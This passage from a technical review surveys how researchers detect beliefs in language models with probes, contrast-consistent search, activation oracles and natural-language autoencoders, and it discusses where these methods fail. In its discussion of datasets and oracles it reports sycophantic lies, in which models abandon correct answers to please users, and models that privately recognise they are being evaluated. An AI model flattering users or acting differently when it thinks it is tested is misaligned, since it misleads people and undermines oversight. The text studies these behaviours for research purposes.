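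When the model stated its confidence, the figure was 4.9%, but this was no improvement, because the model nearly always stated a number close to 1. That left little room for one answer to be lower than another. Matta and colleagues rightly warn against treating such numbers as evidence of coherence.

The 31% is open to doubt too. As Matta and colleagues acknowledge, how often a model gives an answer may not reflect how strongly it believes that answer. The test can also count a factual mistake as incoherence. Suppose a model is sure that the film's director is Ann, whose husband it knows, when the director is actually Beth, whose husband it doesn't know. It will be more confident about the full question than about Beth's husband. Some of the violations may be mistakes of this kind, and others may be due to chance, since there were only 16 answers per question.

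A model's performance also depends on the resources it can use. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule, which says how probabilities should change with new evidence, when they updated their beliefs within a conversation. Models with modern reasoning and the ability to run code did far better, closely approximating the right answer even where no exact formula existed. But if a model gets its credence by running a program, part of the process happens outside the network, and its activations may contain the result but no trace of the calculation.

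Yamin and colleagues compared the two kinds of test. They checked whether a model's probability of disease equalled the weighted average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, as the laws of probability require. The models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one. This shouldn't be surprising, because people also act on inconsistent beliefs. A researcher therefore has to decide how much coherence to require. A search for a state that obeys the probability axioms might find nothing in a model whose decisions follow its stated probabilities quite closely.

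### What a good fit establishes

When one value of z predicts a model's answers across framings and domains, attributing a credence to the model lets us predict what it will probably do in situations we haven't tried. On some philosophical views, being predictable in this way is all there is to having a belief. A researcher can also look for a state that rises and falls with z, which is a more precise target than "what the model thinks about the patient".

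It doesn't show that any such state exists. Each of the 16 prompts contained the patient's whole profile, so the model could work out its answer from scratch each time. It might compute a single estimate of the risk and compare it with the threshold in the prompt. Or it might use one set of learned associations to answer questions about probability and another to decide about screening, and the two might agree because both came from the same medical texts. A single estimate explains the success on new framings more simply, but two sets of associations could produce much the same answers.

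Smolin and Wilder suggest that their method can specify a behaviour, and other researchers can then look for its internal basis. They leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state. Changing the model's activations should give different results depending on whether one state or several separate associations produce the behaviour. If one state is responsible, changing it should shift the stated probability, the screening decision and the bets together, by amounts that match a single change in z. If the model uses separate associations, a change that shifts the stated probability could leave the bets unchanged.

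## Training a probe on the model's activations

To find a state that plays the role of a belief, researchers usually train a probe. They collect labeled statements, run the model on them, record its activations, and choose a layer and a token. They then fit a small model, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on statements not used for fitting. A bad choice at any step can still produce a probe that looks good at first.

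### Statements and labels

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the 6,084 statements that Azaria and Mitchell used for their probes. The statements came in six sets, on subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. Each was labelled 1 if true ("Tripoli is a city in Libya") or 0 if false ("Rome is the name of a country"). About half were true, so a probe that always answered "true" would have been only about 50% accurate.

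More recent datasets cover more kinds of truth. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write paired true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, about 1,200 of each kind. They removed ambiguous statements by hand and added 4,000 short ones about ethical behaviour. Pairing helps keep the true and false statements similar in topic and vocabulary, so that the probe can't use those to tell them apart.

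All of these labels record whether a statement is true, so they will be wrong about the model's beliefs wherever it believes a common misconception. Researchers can reduce the problem by using facts that the model almost certainly knows, but then they don't know whether the probe works on anything harder.

Researchers can also take the labels from the model's behaviour. To study flattery, Ying and colleagues first asked a model science questions with no context and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated the questions with a user who claimed expertise and gave a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled that as a lie. For a credence, a researcher could train the probe to predict a number, using Smolin and Wilder's estimate of z as the label. A numerical label would suit a credence better than a true-or-false one, but any error in the behavioural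 estimate would carry over to the probe.

Another choice is whether to use prepared statements or the model's own answers. The model's own answers are closer to how people will use the probe, but wrong answers may differ from right ones in length or phrasing, and the probe may learn that difference instead. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, dealt with this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The label was 1 if the added word was right and 0 if it was wrong:

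| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| correct | True | 1 |
| correct | False | 0 |
| wrong | True | 0 |
| wrong | False | 1 |

With equal numbers of each kind, neither the answer nor the added word alone predicts the label. On trivia questions like those used for training, conventional probes did better than the new probes in two of three models. On other datasets, the new probes did better in five of six comparisons. Bad labels often produce this pattern of a high score on familiar data and a lower one elsewhere. However, the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

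### Layer and token

Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from the end of each statement, where the model has processed all of it. They used the last word rather than the full stop after finding that the choice made little difference. They also chose late layers, reasoning that a model would have to process grammar and meaning before it could judge truth. The choice of layer mattered more for some subjects than for others. In a 60-layer LLaMA model, probe accuracy on statements about chemical elements was 69% at layer 52, 79% at layer 56 and 76% at layer 60. For capital cities, it was 97% at all three.

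Later results suggest that probes work best near the middle of the network. Bhandari and colleagues' probes did best about halfway through all three of their models, and Ying and colleagues settled on layer 33 of an 80-layer Llama model. Researchers now tend to try many layers and keep the best one. They need to choose it using separate validation data, because if they use the test data, some layer will look good by luck.

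When the model has written a long answer, the last token may no longer be the best one to train on. Ying and colleagues compared training on the last token, on every token separately and on the average of all the tokens, and chose the average. Averaging suits a signal that runs through a whole passage but dilutes one that appears at a single token. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found both kinds of signal in Qwen3-8B, using a tool that describes activations in words. Signs that the model was inventing a fact were about equally common throughout the invented passage, so averaging over it helped. Signs of a secret word were concentrated at the start of the model's turn, so averaging made them harder to find.

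A probe may also work only at the position where it was trained. Bhandari and colleagues tested probes trained on the added "True" or "False" at the end of answers with no added word. The probes still did much better than chance in Gemma, but they were close to chance in Llama, and none gave a significant result in Qwen. Someone who saw only the Qwen result might wrongly conclude that Qwen had no information about whether its answer was correct.

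### Fitting a direction

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how fitting works. Suppose the true statements have activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the false ones have activations (1, −1) and (−1, −1).

The mean-difference probe, a simple design that researchers often use as a baseline, takes the average activation μ of each group and subtracts one from the other:

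w = μ(true) − μ(false)

It then scores a new activation h by how far it lies in the direction w from m, the midpoint between the two averages:

score(h) = w · (h − m)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A positive score counts as true. In the example the averages are (2, 1) and (0, −1), so w = (2, 2) and m = (1, 0):

| Activation h | Label | h − m | Score |
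|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | true | (2, 1) | 6 |
| (1, 1) | true | (0, 1) | 2 |
| (1, −1) | false | (0, −1) | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | false | (−2, −1) | −6 |

The probe classifies all four statements correctly, but it gives the two numbers equal weight even though the second is far more reliable. The second number is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, while the first varies as much within each group as between the two groups' averages. A new true statement at (−2, 1) would score −4, so the probe would classify it as false.

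Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

It finds w and b by minimising a loss over all the labelled statements:

L = −Σ [y · ln p(h) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p(h))] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the label, 1 or 0, and the last term penalises large weights. On the four points, w = (0, 2) and b = 0 would give both true statements a probability of 0.88 and both false ones 0.12. Doubling w would change these to 0.98 and 0.02. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without limit, because scaling up weights that separate the points perfectly always improves the fit. Their direction would approach (0, 1), which ignores the first number, so the probe would classify the new statement at (−2, 1) as true.

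The probe estimates the probability that the label is "true", given the activation. This estimate depends partly on the penalty λ, which the researcher chooses. Interpreting it as the model's own credence requires further evidence.

A third design, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), adjusts the mean difference for how much the activations vary within each group:

w = C⁻¹ (μ(true) − μ(false))

The covariance matrix C measures that variation. In the example, the first number has a variance of 1 within each group and the second has a variance of 0, so C has no inverse. Adding 0.1 to both variances makes C invertible and gives a direction of about (1.8, 20), which gives almost all the weight to the second number.

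Mean difference needs no tuning and works with few examples, but it can give a lot of weight to noise. Logistic regression can use small, reliable differences, including accidental ones in the training set, in which case it will do much better on the training data than on new data. Ying and colleagues compared all three designs and chose logistic regression because it transferred best between their five kinds of truth. Bhandari and colleagues found that LDA was the best of the three on trivia questions in every model, but when they tested Qwen on a dataset about obscure people and things, mean difference beat everything else.

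Some probes are small neural networks, which can combine the numbers in an activation in more complicated ways than a linear probe can. Azaria and Mitchell's had hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Bhandari and colleagues used a similar design, and on trivia its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than that of their best linear probe. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one. But a more powerful probe may work out the answer from other information in the activation, so its success is weaker evidence of what the model had already computed. A linear probe is therefore a sensible place to start, even though it may miss part of the signal.

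### Testing on new statements

A probe's accuracy on its own training data is almost no evidence of what the model represents. With 1,000 statements and 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Ying and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, trained a probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set.

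The training and test sets also need to be separate. If the model gave several answers to one trivia question and these were split between the sets, the probe could do well by recognising the question. Bhandari and colleagues put different questions in each set and kept at most one right and one wrong answer per question for testing. Azaria and Mitchell separated whole subjects, for example by training on everything except animals and testing on animals. This test is harder, and more relevant if the aim is to find a representation of truth in general.

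Accuracy also depends on the threshold the researcher sets between true and false, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the four-point example rose by 10, the probe would classify all four statements as true and its accuracy would fall to 50%, but its AUROC would still be 1. Reporting both is useful because a probe with a high AUROC and poor accuracy may only need a different threshold.

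To check whether a result could be due to chance, Bhandari and colleagues shuffled the test labels 1,000 times and recalculated the AUROC each time. They counted a result as significant only if no shuffle gave an AUROC as high as the original. A significant result means that the scores are related to the labels, but the relation may come from a property that happens to accompany truth in the data.

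### Searching without truth labels

Labels aren't available for questions that nobody can answer, and they will be wrong where people are wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that doesn't need labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one that answers "Yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "No" (x⁻). One of the two is true, but the researcher doesn't have to know which. One difference between the two texts' activations arises because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No"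 texts.

They then fitted a probe of the same form as logistic regression, p(x) = σ(w · h + b), where h is now the adjusted activation. Instead of comparing p with a label, they minimised the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text would meet this condition, so the confidence term pushes the smaller probability towards 0. The consistency term is still needed, because a probe that outputs 0 for every text would minimise the confidence term.

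Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Assigning 0.5 to both would give a total of 0.25. The probe's final probability for "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 here.

Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after correcting for a general preference for one option, and logistic regression trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a model's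 activations can contain the right answer when its output is wrong.

A basic weakness of the method is that properties other than truth can also be opposite in the two texts of a pair. If a model represented what some character in the prompt would say, the "Yes" and "No" texts would differ on that too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed, and that this may be false. The two terms also don't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, which requires labels. They suggested that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true only if both parts are.

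Probes trained on labels are now more common. Bhandari and colleagues use a version of the contrast pair by adding "True" and "False", but they also train their probe on whether each answer was correct.

### True, false and neither

A probe that separates only true from false has to classify every statement as one or the other. In the four-point example, statements at (1, 0) and (5, −4) both score 0, although the second is far from all the training examples. The score can't show whether the model is undecided about a statement or whether the statement is of a different kind.

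The sAwMIL probe (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning) has separate directions for true, false and neither. Dies, Maynard and colleagues used it on sixteen models in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). Their "neither" statements included "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which names two made-up places. A model trained on ordinary text should have no belief about where Norminsk is, and a good probe should distinguish this from disbelief.

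sAwMIL also doesn't require the researcher to choose a token. It treats a statement as a bag of activations, one for each token, and the label applies to the whole bag. In the simplest version of this approach, a bag's score for "true" is the highest score of any token in it:

score(bag) = max over tokens i of (w · hᵢ + b)

"Sparse-aware" means that the method is designed for bags in which only a few tokens carry the signal. Fitting the probe means searching for the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Dies and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the boundary between classes fairly stable, so changes from one experiment to another are more likely to come from the model than from the probe.

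The extra class is useful only if the "neither" examples are varied enough. If they all contain made-up words, the third direction may just detect made-up words. Dies and colleagues also included fictional statements, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and random vectors with the same statistics as real activations. Three-way probes seem clearly better than two-way ones for yes-or-no beliefs, because not believing a claim is different from believing it is false.

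### Single heads and whole propositions

Most probes read the residual stream. A researcher can also train a separate probe on each attention head, using the head's output before the model adds it to the stream. This can show where the information enters the stream and lets later experiments change a smaller part of the model. However, if the information is spread over many heads, no single head's probe will do well.

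Choosing the best of many heads also risks picking some that scored well by chance. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. If none of them carried any information about truth and each probe were tested on 200 statements, accuracies would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the best would probably reach about 61%. If the accuracy of the best heads drops sharply on a fresh set of statements, their earlier scores were probably due to chance.

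All the probes described so far require someone to write down the proposition first. Propositional probes are designed to decode it from the activations instead. Chalmers explains that finding the right concepts isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He cites work by Feng and colleagues (2024) as an example of existing research on decoding whole propositions.

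A propositional probe of this kind works in two stages. Suppose the model reads "Ana lives in Peru and Ben lives in Chad". In the first stage, a set of probes applied to each token detects two people and two countries. The second stage compares the parts of the activations that encode which items belong together, matches Ana with Peru and Ben with Chad, and outputs "Ana lives in Peru" and "Ben lives in Chad". Either stage can fail separately, so the output might pair the right names wrongly or miss a country that no probe was trained to detect.

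This is closer to Chalmers's thought log than a truth probe is, but it covers only the names and relations the researcher included. It also doesn't show whether the model believes what it represents, since the model could represent that Ana lives in Peru in the same way while reading a story it took to be fiction.

### Decoders that answer in words

A decoder is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, rather than with a number. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as LatentQA. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended it to a much wider range of questions.

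Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with some further training. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. After the second layer, the program adds a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions that the studied model had received, yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and requests for up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after the activation. So when someone asks an oracle whether a statement is true, it works much like a probe trained on labels, but people can also ask it questions it wasn't trained on.

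Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that had learned facts that weren't in the prompt. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models had learned the tastes of 100 fictional people. Given only the activations for "My name is" and a name, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. These figures are low, but the facts were stored only in the studied models' weights. The oracle also can't express uncertainty, since its training never rewarded that, and it often answers when it has little evidence.

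In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle directly about a model's beliefs: "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" Language models can favour whichever option comes last, so the researchers also asked the question with the options reversed and averaged the two results.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training of activation oracles in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write questions about the second part that couldn't be answered from the text of the first part alone. The oracle had to answer them from the model's activations on the first part. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one. These changes and two smaller ones raised its score on their set of tests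 from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but it still frequently made things up.

Another approach does without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. A verbaliser V describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from the description. Training reduces the average error:

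L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The formula doesn't require readable text, so both models first learned from ordinary summaries. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that auditors commonly use these autoencoders to examine models before release. The main advantage of the autoencoders is that their descriptions can include something nobody thought to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

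### Checking a decoder's answers

A decoder is a language model, so it can produce a plausible answer without getting it from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked for this by giving an ordinary model the original text instead of the activations. On an older set of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the ordinary model did as well as a LatentQA decoder for Llama (64% each) and better for Ministral (68% against 61%), so accuracy on those questions can't show that a decoder reads anything beyond the input. The decoder also tended to answer from its own knowledge in further tests where it knew facts that the studied model didn't.

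A more informative test keeps the text the same while changing what the model should believe. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact. They inserted the same neutral phrases into its reasoning on both kinds of puzzle and gave the oracle only the activations for those phrases. If the oracle had been reading the model's state, it should have reported missing information more often for the incomplete puzzles, but it gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. This is evidence against using that oracle to find beliefs, though the activations at those phrases may have contained nothing about the missing fact.

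Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, and its AUROC was at most about 0.60. An ordinary probe reached 0.77, but on its own training data, so the real gap is probably smaller. Bauer and colleagues argue that oracles look worse than they are because they tend to answer "No" to everything. On a similar task, the original oracle was 50% accurate but had an AUROC of 0.83 when they compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". This supports using AUROC, but it can't explain Jakkli and colleagues' result, which was already an AUROC.

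Asking the same question repeatedly helps to catch invented answers. In the secret-word game, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. It was right 94.3% of the time when at least eight out of ten attempts agreed, but only 19.4% of cases met that condition. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim in an autoencoder's description was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They advise trusting general themes more than specific details.

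*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify an activation well enough for an autoencoder to rebuild it and still describe it wrongly, just as a false nickname can identify a person. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

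Bazzani and Mossing's results also suggest that reconstruction is an imperfect goal. The descriptions became less useful on some tests as training went on, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Adding a reward for true claims near the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the goal to modeling the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of predicting just one. This limited the growth of false claims during training.

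Most of these checks use claims that anyone can verify against the text, but nobody can look up whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead varied conditions that should affect that belief. Mentions of being tested were more common in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations during safety and capability tests than during ordinary use, including on several tests where the model never said it was being tested. When the researchers rewrote eleven tests to be more realistic, these mentions became less frequent or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

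This is decent evidence that the descriptions track the belief, but it doesn't show how strongly the model holds the belief. The researchers counted a conversation if any of 50 descriptions mentioned a test, so they would have got a different rate with 10 descriptions or 500. A rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model has a credence of 0.2 that it is being tested.

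## Ruling out properties that merely coincide with belief

A probe learns whatever separates the true statements from the false ones in its training data. If the true statements are also the widely believed ones, researchers cannot tell from the labels whether the probe has found truth, popularity or a mixture of the two. A probe that relies on popularity may misclassify statements that are true but not widely believed.

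Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have given a probe high accuracy on the datasets they used, such as being true and easy to verify online, true and commonly believed, true or asserted in textbooks, or simply accepted by scientists. Better data can rule out only some of these, because researchers can only label settled claims, which also tend to be easy to check, widely believed and written down in many places. Including common misconceptions helps a little because the popular answer is false, but the model may share the misconception.

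Doubtful labels make it even harder to tell a probe for truth from a probe for common belief. Azaria and Mitchell's science dataset contains the claim that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. If the claim is labeled "true", a probe for common belief will match the label better than a probe for truth will.

### Adding the word "not"

Negating a sentence is an easy way to remove some of these coincidences. "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" has nearly the same words as "The earth orbits the sun" but the opposite truth value. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a LLaMA model and tested them on negated versions of two datasets, one about science and one about companies.

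Probes trained on the other subjects, which included few negations, were 81% to 83% accurate on the science statements and 37% to 41% accurate on their negations. A score below 50% means that the probes often classified a sentence and its negation the same way. If "not" had no effect on the probes' output, their accuracy on the negations would have been about 18%, so it probably had some effect.

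Levinstein and Herrmann then made the task easier by adding the original science statements and 550 labelled negations of company statements to the training data. Accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but almost nowhere else.

To see how this happens, suppose the first number in the invented two-number activations represents how often a statement's words occur together in ordinary text, and the second represents whether the statement is true. For plain statements the two are correlated, because people mention Canberra with Australia more often than Tripoli with Peru. The mean-difference probe therefore used both, with w = (2, 2) and midpoint m = (1, 0).

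Negation reverses the connection. "Tripoli is not a city in Peru" is true, but its words rarely occur together, so put it at (−1, 1). "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" is false, and its words occur together often, so put it at (3, −1). The scores are:

(2, 2) · (−2, 1) = −2

(2, 2) · (2, −1) = 2

The probe misclassifies both. We can now add four negated statements to the training data, with true ones at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and false ones at (3, −1) and (1, −1). The average of all the true statements becomes (1, 1) and that of the false ones (1, −1), so the new direction is w = (0, 2). Every true statement now scores 2 and every false one −2, so the probe classifies all eight correctly.

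This worked because the new examples made the first number useless for predicting the label. They would not have ruled out a property that still matched the labels. For example, if the second number stood for "widely believed", the same eight points would give the same perfect result.

### One direction for truth or two

In 2024 Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negations by proposing that activations contain two directions related to truth. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other, the polarity direction, also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statements are negated. A probe trained only on statements without negation will pick up both directions.

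Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, finds the two by writing each fact in four forms: plain or negated, and true or false. The mean difference between true and false is t_A for the plain statements and t_N for the negated ones. Then:

general direction ∝ t_A + t_N

polarity direction ∝ t_A − t_N

In the invented example, t_A = (2, 2) and t_N = (−2, 2). Their sum, (0, 4), lies along the truth axis, and their difference, (4, 0), lies along the word-frequency axis. So a polarity direction need not represent a second kind of truth. Any measure of whether the things named in a sentence belong together would behave the same way.

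The relative importance of the two directions changes with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on such sentences, but until about layer 10 they ranked false negated sentences above true ones almost every time. At layer 7 the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction accounted for more after that. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

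Depth can't fully explain the difference in results, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negations in the last nine of 60 layers. They used an older model, more varied sentences and neural-network probes, any of which might explain the difference.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the failure lay in the probe or the model by training new probes on the negated statements. These did as well as probes on the original statements. The activations evidently did distinguish true negations from false ones, but the earlier probes used the wrong direction to detect this. The result doesn't establish that the model has a uniform representation of belief, since each newly trained probe can use a different direction.

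### Consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues justified contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, by arguing that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share, but more features share them than they expected.

Levinstein and Herrmann ran the method on LLaMA, using pairs made of a sentence and its negation. The probes minimized both terms of the loss almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest score the method allows. At two of the three layers, the probes' average output was 0.97 or 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.04 or 0.01 for negated ones. They had learned to detect negation, even though the researchers had subtracted the average difference between the two kinds of sentence.

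Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency condition. In principle, a probe could track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. It would give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text for even questions, and the reverse for odd ones. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, so the loss would be zero even though the probe ignores whether the answers are true. In practice, a probe can only use features that the activations contain in a suitable form, and Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that it tends to use the most prominent one.

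Requiring more coherence would not solve this, because the laws of probability hold for every proposition, including propositions about popularity. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* adds a clustering step to the normalisation, which removes additional prominent features before the search begins. This makes it more likely that the search finds knowledge, but does not guarantee it.

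### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained and tested on the same kind had AUROCs above 0.95. A probe trained on any one kind also did well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. If the probes had learned quirks of one subject, they should have done much worse on the others.

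Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on two datasets. One contained the sycophantic lies, in which the model had switched to the user's answer. In the other, called "expectation-inverted", the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement followed. Ying and colleagues count the true statements in this dataset as lies because the user expects falsehoods.

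These failures have different implications. A probe for truth should have succeeded on the sycophancy data, because the honest answer there is normally also the correct one. The result was much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had first answered correctly. In the expectation-inverted data, a probe for literal truth should score close to 0, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for what the user expects should score close to 1. The score of 0.55 suggests that the instruction to pretend disrupted the signal or that the probes had partly picked up both literal truth and the user's expectations.

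A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every domain, about as well as the best probe for each. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. The result does show that some general direction exists. But the joint probe has to score true statements high in ordinary contexts and low after the instruction to be dishonest, so it can't be measuring literal truth. It may be measuring something closer to honesty in context.

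Ying and colleagues also looked for a geometric explanation of transfer. The usual measure of whether two probe directions agree is the cosine of the angle between them, but it treats all directions in activation space alike, and activations vary along relatively few. They therefore weighted it by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Suppose two probes have the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3), and only the first coordinate varies in the test data, with a variance of 1. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem to disagree strongly. The weighted cosine is 1, which is more informative here because both probes rank the test statements in the same order.

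Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. The 98% figure is less surprising given that the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe that correlates with it must do well too. Calculating the measure also requires labelled data from the new domain, which a researcher could use to test the probe directly. The measure is mainly useful for showing that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that a model has several separate notions of truth.

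Chat training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like the other kinds. Probes trained on four of the kinds scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. In Qwen models, the same change appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

To test whether general and specific truth directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, removed the component of each activation along the probe's direction, and trained another probe on what remained. Repeating this gave several orthogonal directions, the first of which was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing a total of 14 directions shared by all or some of the domains, they still found directions that were accurate on one domain and close to chance on the rest. They call this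 a spectrum of truth directions, from general to specific. However, the most specific directions may reflect quirks of individual datasets, since a quirk would also produce a direction that works on only one dataset. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that wrote much of the data may have introduced such quirks.

They tested whether these directions affect answers by steering the smaller Llama 8B. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they compared the log-probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions increased the gap between the two by 0.05 on average, which raises the ratio of their probabilities by about 5%. Steering along the general direction reduced the gap by 0.07, and steering along the sycophancy direction reduced it by more. The specific directions helped by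 making wrong answers less likely, mostly on questions where the model already favoured the right answer.

These are small effects in one small model, so they can't show conclusively which directions the model uses. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may just be a sum of specific ones, which a probe can detect even though the model never uses the sum itself. The test also favoured directions learned from factual statements, because all the questions were factual. Still, the direction that best detected falsehood everywhere did not help the model give right answers, which a belief should do.

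### Rewording, harder tasks and instructions

If a direction represents belief, small changes of wording shouldn't affect it. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version for ten models. On the plain statements, the probes' AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.96. It fell steadily as the text became less like ordinary English, and it fell even for questions that the model could answer correctly in their original form. Of the models they compared, the largest, Llama 70B, was the most sensitive to these changes.

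Translation also caused a sharp drop, although the translated sentences were no less predictable to the models than the originals. Strange text is therefore a less likely explanation here, but mistakes by the translation program could account for some of the drop.

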